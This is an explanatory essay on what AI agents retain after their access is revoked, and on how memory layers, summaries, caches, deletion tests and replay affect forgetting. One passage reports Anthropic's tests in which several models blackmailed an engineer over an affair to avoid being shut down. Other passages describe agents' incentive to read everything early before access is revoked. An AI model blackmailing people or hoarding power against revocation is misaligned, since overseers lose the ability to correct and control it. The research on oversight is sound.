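A designer might try to discourage agents from holding access by penalizing them for it. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for every step on which the agent can read the note, and the agent has to open the safe 20 times. An agent that requests access each time and gives it back afterwards incurs a total penalty of 0.20, while one that reads the code once and remembers it incurs 0.01 and opens the safe just as often. The penalty therefore favours the behaviour that leaves the agent with the most retained power. The agent that remembers the code also looks more restrained in a permission log, because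 it held access for one step instead of 20.

The prospect of revocation adds to the incentive. Suppose the agent needs to open the safe once, and the operator will revoke its access before then with probability q. An agent that reads the note now gives up 0.01 and is certain to succeed. An agent that waits will give up the same 0.01 later if it can still read the note, and otherwise has only its three guesses. Reading now is better by about 0.99 × q, so the agent has more reason to read everything useful early when the operator is more likely to revoke its access.

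How many agents would have such a reason depends on their goals. Tarsney imagines an agent with random goals. When one option allows everything another does and something more, this agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one. Knowing the code, for example, lets an agent open the safe or leave it shut, but an agent that wants it shut gains nothing by reading the note. Tarsney adds that such clear comparisons are rare because real choices usually involve giving something up. Information is nearly an exception when reading takes almost no effort, as it does for an agent with an open mailbox.

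Penalizing an agent for retained power at the moment of reading would remove the advantage of reading once and remembering. The agent would receive a penalty of 0.9997 for reading the code, however briefly it held the note. But an agent that is supposed to open the safe would receive the same penalty, and might decide not to do its job. An operator setting such a penalty has to trade the usefulness of a grant against its revocability. Plotting the best available combinations of the two gives a revocability frontier.

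### What agents can do with what they remember

Retained power is a single number, but operators will care about how an agent can use it. For example, the agent could regain access with the database password from the mailbox, and the database may hold more secrets and passwords.

An agent can also use what it knows to finish a legitimate task faster. If the office agent has spent a week learning which suppliers pay late, it can handle next month's letters better than its twin, even without access to the mailbox. The operator often wants to keep this benefit, but a measure that counts it together with the stolen password would give the operator a reason to erase both.

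The remaining use of retained knowledge is to pressure people not to intervene, for example by threatening to reveal something about their private lives. The AI company Anthropic tested this in fictional scenarios in 2025. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company's model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail to prevent its own shutdown.

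The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the test. The testers gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

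Anthropic then gave models from other companies the same kind of test, as part of its research on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model independently chooses harmful actions to achieve its goals. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat gives a range of 65% to 96% for leading models.

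In these experiments, models turned a fact from someone's email into leverage without being told to. The experiments tested a threatened shutdown, and the testers had given the models a usable secret and a reason to use it, so the results don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary office work. Closing the mailbox after the model had read about the affair would not have removed the leverage, as long as the model could still send a message to somebody.

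The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Anthropic had trained them on stories in which fictional AI characters face similar situations, decide against blackmail and explain their reasons. What the models choose to do has changed a lot, at least in that evaluation, but their retained power is the same because it measures what an agent could do with a secret. The difference between what an agent chooses to do and what it could do matters if an attacker takes control of the agent, or if the operator passes its notes to a model without that training.

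### What shutdown adds

Shutting an agent down does more than revoke its access to a source. An agent that isn't running can't send a threat or use any permission, including ones the operator forgot to withdraw. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Similarly, Tarsney says a destroyed agent has one option, which is to do nothing. The agent and its twin are then equally powerless, so retained power is zero for every goal.

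That holds for as long as the agent stays off. A terminal state is permanent by definition, but an operator can usually restart a software agent. Shutdown alone deletes nothing the agent has saved, so if the agent wrote the safe's code in a notes file, the file is still there. If the operator restarts the agent on Monday with the same notes and a working keypad, it opens the safe with probability 1. A different agent that receives the file can do the same while the first one stays off.

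## Where an agent keeps what it has read

After a restart, an agent can still open the safe only if something outside the model stored the code and supplies it again. Current agents have many stores that can do this. Within a week, the database password and the takeover date from the office agent's mailbox can reach nearly all of them.

### The stateless case

A language model computes its output from the text it receives and from its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. In most deployed systems the weights stay fixed, so reading a password in an email does not change the model. The agent retains the password because the program around the model keeps a history of the conversation, including every tool result, and sends it to the model again at each step. If the program discards that history when the session ends and the agent has saved nothing elsewhere, the next session starts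 without the password, and the agent can do no more than an identical agent that never read it.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call such an agent episodic. An agent is persistent if information from earlier sessions can affect what it does later, regardless of how long it runs. An agent that wakes once a day and reads its notes is therefore persistent, and one that runs around the clock is episodic if it clears everything between requests. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger context window doesn't make an agent persistent, because the window's contents don't automatically carry over to the next session. A larger window does allow longer sessions, so an agent that worked through the whole backlog in one session could still quote Monday's mail on Friday.

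With fixed weights, then, persistence is a choice made by whoever builds the program, and not a property of the model.

### From tool result to summary

Suppose the agent opens the email with the password on Tuesday, and an hour later opens a message that gives 14 March as the takeover date. The program adds both to the history as tool results. From there they enter the context window, the text a language model can use when it produces its next output. The agent can quote both exactly as long as they stay in the window.

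Reading the messages also creates a numerical copy. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model calculates arrays of numbers called keys and values and uses them to process later tokens. Recalculating them for the whole history at every step would be slow and expensive, so providers save them in a KV cache. OpenAI's cache holds these numbers and not the tokens, and it covers tool results as well as messages. A KV cache is a derived copy, meaning a summary, plan, index entry or cached computation that carries information from an original record.

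The provider's servers use a saved entry only when a new request begins with exactly the same text, so the agent can't search this cache. If the program removes Tuesday's email from the history, later requests no longer match the old entry beyond that point, but the entry may remain for a while. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which starts again each time the entry is used. OpenAI's newer models keep entries for at least 30 minutes, and developers can pay for a 12-hour minimum, which sets no deadline for deletion. The cache is on the servers that run the model, so the operator usually has to wait for it to expire.

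Some designs use cached computation as longer-term memory, which makes the cached copy more important. Lin and colleagues describe a recommendation system that stores the cached state of a user's profile and reuses it across requests. In another system, reusing a cached state could lead to a different decision than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the cached state carried information from the context that produced it. Removing a secret from the visible text in such a system might not remove the secret's influence.

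By Wednesday the history may be too long for the context window. Many agents then use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's servers, and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. The default instruction in AWS's *Compaction* is to record the state of the task, the next steps and what has been learned. Whether a secret survives therefore depends on whether the model expects to need it. "Finish the supplier contracts before 14 March" will probably survive, while the password for an unrelated database probably won't. But Ding and colleagues warn that summaries can lose exactly the date or identifier that a later action requires, so compaction can't be relied on to remove a secret either.

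Developers can replace Anthropic's default instruction with their own, such as an instruction to leave out credentials. OpenAI's version is harder to check because it returns an encrypted item "not intended to be human-interpretable". An operator can discard the whole item but can't read it to find out whether it contains the password.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler method that clears old tool results once the conversation passes a set length. This would remove the email but not a sentence in which the agent had already repeated the password. Freeing space in the context window can also move a secret into longer-lasting storage. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compacts by default when the window is 90% full. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect first warns it to save content to memory, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. An agent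 that follows the warning might copy the password into a file just before the email leaves the window.

### Notes and persistent memory

Persistent memory consists of records kept outside the model and supplied to it in later sessions. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window but writes notes for itself in ordinary text files. This note-taking is on by default for sessions on the user's own computer. Claude decides what to save, which can include deadlines and where to find information outside the project. At the start of a session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. Claude opens the more detailed files when it needs them.

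If the office agent worked this way, a line in the index about 14 March would be in its context at the start of every session. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the record of where it came from is gone.

It also matters whether a note contains the information itself or only says where to find it. If the agent wrote "The database login is in Tom's email of 3 February", the note is useless after the operator closes the mailbox, unless somebody reopens it, whereas a note containing the login is as useful as before.

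Larger memories need a search index. A common type of index converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with a query, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The index entry is another derived copy of the passage, and it determines which later questions bring the passage back into the context window.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Disconnecting an app prevents future access to it, but past conversations that used its content remain. A user who disconnects Gmail is in much the same position as the office agent's operator on Friday evening.

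### Copies elsewhere

An agent can delegate part of its work to a sub-agent, a separate agent with its own context window. If the office agent writes "check these contracts before the takeover on 14 March", the sub-agent has the date too. In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally starts without the main agent's notes and may have its own memory directory. A fork inherits the whole conversation, so it would also receive the password.

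Programs also save records that aren't meant for the agent. Logs record what happened, and checkpoints save copies of a run so that it can resume after a crash. These can become memory if somebody later gives the agent a way to read them. Claude, for example, can use a tool to search a user's past chats unless the user turns this off.

Finally, a record may become training data for a later model. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user has left the relevant setting on, but by default it doesn't train on content from business accounts. Deleting the original chat doesn't remove information that training has already put into a model's weights.

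The table shows the usual arrangement for each layer, though products differ.

| Layer | What writes it | Default lifetime | Can the agent reach it unaided? | Who can delete it | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result in the history | The program that runs the agent | The session, or longer if the program saves transcripts | Yes, while the program keeps sending it | Operator | Context window, logs |
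| Context window | The program, anew at each step | One step | Yes | Operator, by changing what the program sends | KV cache and everything the agent writes |
| KV cache | The provider's servers | Minutes to hours | Only when a request begins with the same text | Provider | Later output |
| Compaction summary | The model | Until the next compaction or the end of the session | Yes | Operator | Later summaries, notes |
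| Plans and notes | The agent | Until somebody deletes the file | Yes, if it can read files | Operator or agent | Context window, persistent memory |
| Persistent memory | The agent or a background process | Until somebody deletes it or the system rewrites it | Yes, some automatically and some by search | User or operator, often the agent too | Later sessions, search index |
| Search index | Indexing software | Until deletion or re-indexing | Only with a query that matches | Whoever runs the index | Context window |
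| Logs | The program and the provider | A period that each of them sets | Not without a tool for reading them | Operator and provider, each for its own logs | Persistent memory, training data |
| Checkpoints | The program | A period that the operator sets | No, the program has to restore them | Operator | The whole restored context |
| Messages to sub-agents | The main agent | The sub-agent's session, or longer if it takes notes | The recipient can | Whoever runs the sub-agent | The recipient's own layers |
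| Training data | The model's developer | A period that the developer sets | Only through a model trained on it | Developer | Weights of later models |

The operator can delete most of these layers if the whole agent runs on the company's own machines. With a hosted model, the operator doesn't control the KV cache or some of the logs. Deleting one layer also doesn't remove information already copied from it into other layers. If the operator erases the conversation but not the notes, the next session can load the date from the notes, and a new summary may then include it.

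### Why products add memory

Agents forget unless someone builds them a memory, and companies do this mainly because users don't like repeating themselves. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory. The saved memories introduced in April 2024 depended largely on explicit requests, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. Using them could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on past chats without being asked. The 2026 version relies mainly on this process and also updates memories as time passes, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went to Singapore in July 2026".

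Microsoft gives a similar reason, writing that memory turns a "stateless tool into a learning collaborator". Ding and colleagues find memory attractive because it lets an agent adapt to a person or a codebase without retraining. Anthropic turns memory on by default on its Free, Pro and Max plans, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude's chat assistant and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. A detail from a Cowork task can therefore turn up later in a chat, although each project has a separate memory.

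An operator could avoid most of this by starting a new session for every letter and giving the office agent no memory. The agent would then have to work out again each time which suppliers pay late, and would struggle with a dispute that runs through twenty letters.

A compromise is to allow memory but keep certain information out of it. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* recommends blocking passwords, API keys and payment data, and recording health information only if the user has explicitly provided it. Anthropic doesn't let Claude's memory store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. These filters might catch the password and the diagnosis in the office agent's mailbox. The takeover date is much harder because it looks like any other deadline in the agent's notes.

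Microsoft also recommends labelling every memory with its provenance (the sources it was made from) and tracking where the memory has spread. Its M365 Copilot logs when a memory changes. Microsoft describes full tracing, from a memory's source to its effect on later interactions, as a goal.

### Stored and usable

A stored record affects what an agent does only when the agent retrieves it. Suppose the office agent filed the password in a note about a database migration. On Monday somebody asks which suppliers pay late, and the search returns other notes, so the agent behaves as if it had never seen the password. A month later somebody asks how the migration is going, and the search returns the note with the password. An operator who tested the agent only with questions about suppliers would have concluded that the password was gone.

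Information can also affect an agent's behaviour without ever appearing in its output. An agent might note that the legal department wants no supplier meetings in the week of 14 March, then offer suppliers other dates without mentioning a takeover. Searching its messages for the word "takeover" would find nothing. Ding and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which a stored preference silently sets the details of a tool call. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once said they live near San Francisco and later gets local suggestions. ChatGPT may list the sources it used below a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not include every factor that shaped the reply.

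### What the surveys found about forgetting

Several surveys cover agent memory, and they differ in what they mean by forgetting. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides memory into text and similar units, model weights, and internal states such as cached computations. It treats discarding information as part of how a memory evolves, alongside merging duplicates and resolving contradictions. The aim is to remove information with little use, which is sensible, but a rule based on usefulness would tend to keep a working password.

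Lin and colleagues examine memory from a security perspective and list verified forgetting among five requirements for governing it. They compared their survey with twelve others and judged that none fully set out such requirements, though three did so in part. This comparison is weaker evidence than a count of the underlying research, because researchers have an interest in finding gaps that their own work fills.

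Ding and colleagues collected 435 works and recorded which stages of the memory lifecycle each one addressed, allowing several per work. Of these, 269 addressed retrieving information, 200 addressed writing it, 88 addressed auditing, and only 66, or about 15%, addressed forgetting. Rollback, which means restoring an earlier state, came up in 27, and none of these reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

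The count doesn't cover the whole literature, and a second coder who checked a sample agreed with the first on most of the labels. The share in the wider literature is probably lower than 15%, because most of the search rounds deliberately looked for work on deletion, rollback and related topics. However, the share of works that addressed forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

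## What survives when a memory record is deleted

Deleting a record from an agent's memory can leave summaries and other derived copies in place, and other records may point to the same fact. Between July and October 2026, several research groups deleted or revoked information in agents' memories and measured how often the agents could still use it. None of the groups changed the model's weights, so anything the agents recovered came from text still in the store.

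### Summaries that outlast their source

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that has seen a secret with an identical agent that has not. The test uses 200 fictional users, each with a made-up code. One agent receives a message containing the code, and the other receives a neutral message. The test software then writes a summary of each agent's memory, deletes the message and asks the agent for the code. Everything else is the same, so if only the first agent can answer, it must have learned the code from the deleted message.

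With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, one direct question recovered the exact code for 68% of the users, and for 64% of a second set of 200, which the software generated from different templates and vocabulary. The twins never produced a code. Cleverer questioning raised the recovery rate only to about 74% at best, and across all the repeated tests, 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came on the first question.

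The code survived because the summary had joined the text of all the records word for word, and deleting the message didn't change the summary. Saleh and colleagues also tested flat memory, which holds only the original messages. It had no summary to repeat the code, so once the deletion removed the copy planted by the test, the agent recovered nothing.

Summaries rarely repeat everything, so the result describes a case where the secret was certain to be copied. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, used summaries that leave out information. They hid random tokens, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in long chat histories, which they stored as raw messages, lists of key facts or one-sentence summaries. An attacker then asked for the token directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or sent a fake debugging command.

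In tests on 500 histories, storing key facts instead of raw messages reduced what the attacker obtained even before any deletion. The share of tokens obtained fell from 73% to 29% with Google's Gemma 3 12B and from 70% to 28% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents became only about five percentage points worse at answering ordinary questions about the user.

To measure what deletion added, Chen and colleagues defined a forgetting residue score for each tier, or layer, of the memory:

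FRS(t) = E[share of planted tokens recovered from tier t after deletion]

Here t is either the raw messages or the summaries, and E is the average over the test cases. The reported score is the higher of the two, and is zero if the attacker recovers nothing. The experiment applied five deletion modes to 50 histories. The table gives the scores for Gemma.

| Deletion mode | Memory of raw messages | Memory of key facts |
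|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing (control) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Remove the token from the raw text only | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Also rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned text | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove the token from every tier and drop empty entries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replace the token with a redaction mark in every tier | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cleaning only the raw text was no better than doing nothing when the memory held key facts. The score was 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.19 with Gemma when the memory held one-sentence summaries. The score fell to zero when the operator also rewrote, dropped or redacted the summaries.

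Those zeros come from a small sample, and Saleh and colleagues calculate that 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The score also counts only exact copies of a random string and cannot detect leaks from a search index or a cache. Chen and colleagues found that summaries tend to lose random strings and keep facts that can be paraphrased. The diagnosis in the office agent's mailbox would therefore be more likely than the password to survive in a summary, and a search for its original wording might not find it.

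### Secrets in separate parts

A secret can also survive when no stored text contains all of it. Saleh and colleagues built codes from a region, a word and a number, stored the three parts in separate labelled records, and gave the model a public rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memory states they checked contained the complete code. When asked once, Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium still produced it in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

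In the main experiment, a quarter of the users had also spread their code over several messages, and Qwen never reassembled any of those codes. The later test supplied every part and the rule, which made the task much easier. Whether a secret survives in scattered parts therefore depends partly on what else the agent knows.

When the memory lacked the number, no model produced the full code, but the region and the word each still appeared in 66% to 100% of replies. An attacker would only have to guess the number. A test that checks for the complete code would score this as successful forgetting.

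Saleh and colleagues also found that their scoring could hide a leak. They instructed the models to put the answer in one field of the reply, but the scoring program read a different field. Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero on one set of 104 users, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 cases, respectively. Anyone testing a deletion should therefore save and search the raw replies.

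### Following the record of sources

If the operator knows which records went into each summary, deleting a record can also trigger the deletion of summaries built from it. Saleh and colleagues tested this with a method they call recorded-lineage closure. The software stores a list of sources with every summary. When somebody deletes a record, the software discards each summary that lists it and rebuilds the summary from the remaining sources. Recovery fell to zero in every test of this method, including the one with separate parts.

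That result follows from the test's design. The software wrote every summary itself, so the provenance of each one was complete and deletion could not miss any descendant. Saleh and colleagues therefore describe closure as an idealised upper limit on what such deletion can achieve.

Provenance is harder to record in real agents. If the office agent's plan to finish the contracts before 14 March draws on the takeover email, but its program lists only the contracts as the source, deleting the email leaves the plan in place and the deletion log shows no error. Without a reliable list of sources, the operator might have to replay the whole session with the secret removed.

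Deleted information can also return if the agent saves it again. In one test, Qwen could give a code it had recovered in a fresh session in all 76 cases when the software let it save its answer, compared with 64 without saving. Saving had no consistent effect on the other two models. Saleh and colleagues tried a filter that stored a protected fingerprint of the deleted code and refused to save an exact match. The filter kept the agent from saving the code again, but the agent recovered it just as often because the old summary was still there. Such a filter is useful after the operator has removed the existing copies, but it still misses a reworded secret.

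### Ordinary messages that imply a secret

Complete provenance would not be enough for some secrets, because messages unrelated to the original disclosure can imply the same fact. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 such secrets into fifteen long fictional conversations about work, family and friends. Each conversation covers one to three months and has about 2,900 messages. The researchers designed the facts and evidence by hand and used a language model only to phrase the dialogue.

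In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a consulting firm, Arden Advisory, that belongs to the chief financial officer's wife. One message states this directly. Seven others, E1 to E7, together imply it through four connected facts without stating it.

| Link | One message | Another message |
|---|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | E1: the contract with Arden | E2: a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden |
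| Nina Shah owns Arden | E3: the firm's official filing | E4: a letter from Nina as Arden's owner |
| Ravi and Nina are married | E5: a dinner hosted by Ravi and his wife Nina | E6: a table for their wedding anniversary |
| Ravi Shah is the CFO | E2: the same note | E7: a staff list |

A sufficient set is a smallest combination of messages that implies the secret. E2, E3 and E5 form one, since E2 supplies two of the links. There are eight in this example. A cut is a group of evidence messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set, and the minimal cut is the smallest such group. In symbols, a deletion X forgets the secret when:

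D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

D is the set of messages that state the secret directly. The first condition requires X to delete them all, and the second requires it to delete at least one message from every combination that implies the secret.

Deleting E1 and E3 from the example doesn't protect the secret, because it can still be inferred from the hiring note, Nina's letter and the dinner. Deleting E5 and E6 does, because the inference depends on Ravi and Nina being married and no other message shows that. On average, each of the 456 secrets has about eight evidence messages and sixteen different sets of messages that are enough to reveal it. The smallest deletion that protects a secret averages three messages and never exceeds five.

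Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets that a model identifies when it uses the memory system's own search. Residual recovery is the share that the same model identifies when it is given every surviving item derived from the disclosure or the evidence, so a weak search cannot lower the score. Both tests use a question with four possible answers and let the model decline. Without the memory, the model identified none of the secrets.

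The tests covered five memory designs with four models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. In the last two rows of the table, the system deletes the disclosure and ten other messages, which it takes from the twenty that its own search returns for the user's request.

| What the system deletes | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The disclosure and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
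| Also the ten highest-ranked messages | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Also ten messages chosen by a model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

Ten deletions would have been enough to remove all the evidence for any secret. The main problem was that the search seldom found that evidence. For the Arden request, the search ranked the seven evidence messages between 3rd and 141st, behind messages about an Arden Hotel, an address on Arden Street and a different Nina. The twenty candidates included only E1 and E3 of the seven. Thirty candidates also included E2, but the model kept it, apparently because it looked like a routine note about a hire. The model deleted both E5 and E6 only when it was given fifty candidates.

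Tests on 144 of the secrets showed the same pattern. Deleting all twenty candidates instead of ten still left 43% to 51% of the secrets recoverable in two memory systems and 66% to 72% in a third. Widening the search to sixty candidates and deleting ten was more effective, lowering the share of secrets still recoverable by 13 to 24 percentage points. Secrets that linked several people or companies were the hardest to remove, even though they had the smallest cuts, because their evidence shared names with the request but few other words.

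Cleaning up also made the agent's own answers a less reliable test of the deletion. In the simplest store, which keeps every message and writes no summaries, native recovery missed 5% to 9% of the recoverable secrets before deletion and 76% to 82% after the model-guided cleanup. The cleanup removes what the search finds easily, so the search tends to miss what remains when somebody later asks a question. But somebody could still find it with a different question or a better search tool.

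Residual recovery is a demanding standard because it gives the model the right evidence, already picked out from thousands of messages, and four answers to choose from. An attacker with a copy of the memory would have to find that evidence first. Zhang and colleagues also made sure every secret had a trail, so their results don't show how often real secrets have one. And their deletion methods reused search tools built for answering questions. A tool that followed names from message to message could have reached a complete cut for the Arden secret within ten candidates, but they didn't test one.

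The office agent's secrets would differ a lot in how easily the agent could infer them from its remaining records. It could not infer a random database password from ordinary correspondence, but it might infer a planned takeover from travel bookings and lawyers' invoices, or a diagnosis from appointments and sick notes. To remove either of those two, the operator would have to consider deleting messages that look harmless, some of which the agent may need for its work.

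### Records marked invalid

Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems with outdated policies rather than secrets, and found that the systems don't reliably enforce revocation marks. In each of nine scenarios, an old rule permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer rule forbade it.

The systems failed in three ways. When cognee, langmem and mem0 received the change as ordinary text, they never marked the old rule as invalid. Zep marked it in most scenarios but did not pass the mark to the application, so the application could not filter by it. Graphiti, when given an explicit mark, stored it and passed it to the application, but its search ignored the mark. The same happened with mem0 when the researchers switched off its default filter.

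In those last two set-ups, the agents acted on the old rule in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across nine models and did not depend on how capable the model was. The agents saw the text of both rules but not the mark, so even a strong model could not tell which was in force. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%.

Checking the mark at retrieval, before the agent read anything, lowered the rate of unsafe actions to zero. Mem0's default filter makes this check, and with it on, the agents never took the unsafe action, even though the store held the same data.

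For systems without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictions among the retrieved facts and withholds the older fact if it can tell which one is older. The guard stopped every unsafe action in mem0 when mem0 had recorded no marks. On Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, because Zep had split the policies into several pieces. In some systems it also withheld valid facts, and on cognee the agents did slightly worse with the guard than without it.

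An operator could hide a secret by marking its record and filtering out marked records. The operator probably could not rely on a search for contradictions to find the record, because no later fact contradicts a diagnosis in the way that a new database password contradicts the old one. But the secret would remain in the store, where any program that reads the memory without the filter could retrieve it.

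The agent's own notes can also get past the filter. Shen and colleagues took decisions that agents had made under the old rule and saved them as new records. Even with the filter on, later agents made the unsafe choice in 72% to 83% of runs, because the new records had no mark. When Graphiti processed the notes in its usual way, it stored only 12% of them, and agents made the unsafe choice in 8% to 13% of runs.

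### Asking the agent to forget

In the tests so far, the software had a specific record to delete or mark, or at least received an explicit order to clean up. But a user may simply tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems and on models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, that had the whole conversation in their context window.

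The best combination fully satisfied two of the 135 requests, and most combinations satisfied none. To fully satisfy a request, the agent had to have stored the fact in the first place, stop revealing it even under five kinds of attack, keep unrelated memories, and still be able to learn similar facts. On direct questions alone, the success rate ranged from 7% to 54%.

Often a request to forget did not change the stored memory. A simple search-based system saved "please forget my address" as another message alongside the address. Other systems forgot or withheld unrelated information. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the LangMem system retained only 20% of the unrelated facts that the researchers checked. DeepSeek, given the whole conversation, often declined to answer questions about things nobody had asked it to forget.

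Requests to replace a fact looked more successful. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value was usually still in memory, and attacks made the systems reveal it. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with outdated policies, where an agent that gives the current answer may still have the old one.

### How far the results agree

The experiments all show that removing or marking one record is reliable only if that record is the sole route to the information. How much is left afterwards varies, mostly because the researchers planted different things. The random codes used by Saleh and Chen and their colleagues are easy to trace because no model could guess one, but they aren't connected to other facts. The invented deals and family connections in Zhang and colleagues' conversations are closer to what people want to hide, and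 far more of them survived.

Model size matters more in some of these tests than in others. Even a small model can repeat a code that a summary contains word for word, so the results of Saleh and colleagues would probably hold for larger models. Joining clues from several messages is harder, and stronger models may recover secrets that the tested models missed. They may also refuse more often. GPT-4o-mini never revealed a token in response to the fake debugging command, although the token was in its memory and direct questions could elicit it.

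Asking the agent and inspecting the store can therefore give opposite answers. If the agent refuses to answer or its search fails, the memory looks cleaner than it is. Searching the store for the exact secret misses indirect evidence and parts of the secret stored separately. Zhang and colleagues came closest to combining the two approaches, but only because they had written the evidence and knew where all of it was. An operator lacks that knowledge about a real mailbox.

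The researchers also ran all of these experiments in memory stores they could list, search and reset. They did not check server logs, backups or a provider's cache for secrets, and no experiment tested weights, memory and tools together.

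## Returning a running agent to the state before it read a secret

An operator who can't find every copy of a secret could instead return the agent to its state before it read the secret and rerun the rest of the session without it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out when this removes every effect of the secret and how much computation it takes. The method covers the whole state of a running agent, including its conversation, summaries, unfinished plans and KV cache, whereas the deletion experiments worked on stored records.

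### Matching the never-exposed twin

Yao and colleagues describe a session as a series of T steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a user's message or a tool result, and moves to a new state:

R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

Here o(t) is the observation at step t, R(t) is the agent's state after it, and F stands for everything the model and the surrounding program do in between. The secret first arrives at step τ (the Greek letter tau). The never-exposed twin starts in the same state and receives the same observations, except that the secret is missing from the one at step τ:

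R′(t) = F(R′(t − 1), o′(t))

A method achieves exact forgetting if it turns the agent's final state, R(T), into the twin's, R′(T). Yao and colleagues call this execution-state unlearning because it changes the state of a running agent without changing the model's weights.

This standard is stricter than checking whether the agent can still repeat a password. An agent would fail if its plans still reflected the takeover date, or if it had lost its notes on supplier contracts along with the date. But the twin has read all the other mail, so an agent that matches it perfectly can still infer whatever that mail implies.

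### Why ten steps are enough

Suppose the office agent's session has 40 steps and it reads the database password at step 31. For the first 30 steps, the agent and its twin are identical because they start in the same state and receive the same observations, and F takes identical agents with the same observation to the same next state. The saved state R(30) is therefore also the twin's state after step 30. The operator can reuse it, whereas a full reset would repeat those 30 steps unnecessarily.

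The operator has to treat everything from step 31 onwards as affected. Each step starts from the whole of the previous state, so the password may have influenced a summary at step 33 or a plan at step 35. To prove that it didn't, the operator would need to know which parts of the state the model used for each word it wrote, and Yao and colleagues assume that nobody has this information.

The remedy is to restore R(30) and rerun steps 31 to 40 with the password removed. The replay starts in the same state as the twin and receives the same observations, so by the same reasoning as before it ends in R′(40).

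The replay takes 40 − 31 + 1 = 10 steps, or T − τ + 1 in general. No exact method can guarantee fewer, because the operator has saved only the real session's states, and in the worst case none of those after step 30 matches the twin's. R(30) is then the latest usable state, and the operator must run F once for each remaining step. A full reset takes all 40 steps.

The length of the replay therefore depends on how long the agent kept working after it read the secret. If the operator notices immediately, the replay covers one step. If the agent read the password on Monday morning and the operator finds out on Friday, the replay covers nearly the whole week and saves almost nothing compared with a reset.

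### What the tests found

To replay a run, the program needs a provenance record of when the secret entered and what the agent made from it. The part of the KV cache computed before the secret arrived doesn't depend on anything later, so the checkpoints can be very small, and the program can restore that part by cutting off everything after it. The program then supplies the recorded observations without the secret, and the model rewrites any replies and summaries that may depend on the secret. Tools with outside effects run only in simulation so that the agent doesn't, for example, send the same payment twice. Yao and colleagues call this procedure selective replay.

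They tested it on 280 short sessions adapted from three benchmarks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In each session, the agent read a secret from its memory or a tool result and used it in an answer, and often in a summary or plan. The researchers then applied a forgetting method and gave the agent a new task, such as booking an appointment near the user's home. In a smaller set of sessions, they tried six probes, including a direct question and a request to say what the agent had been told to forget.

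Another test checked for influence that leaves no trace in the text. The user ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrew that preference, after which the agent chose between the two. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the ruled-out provider 32% of the time.

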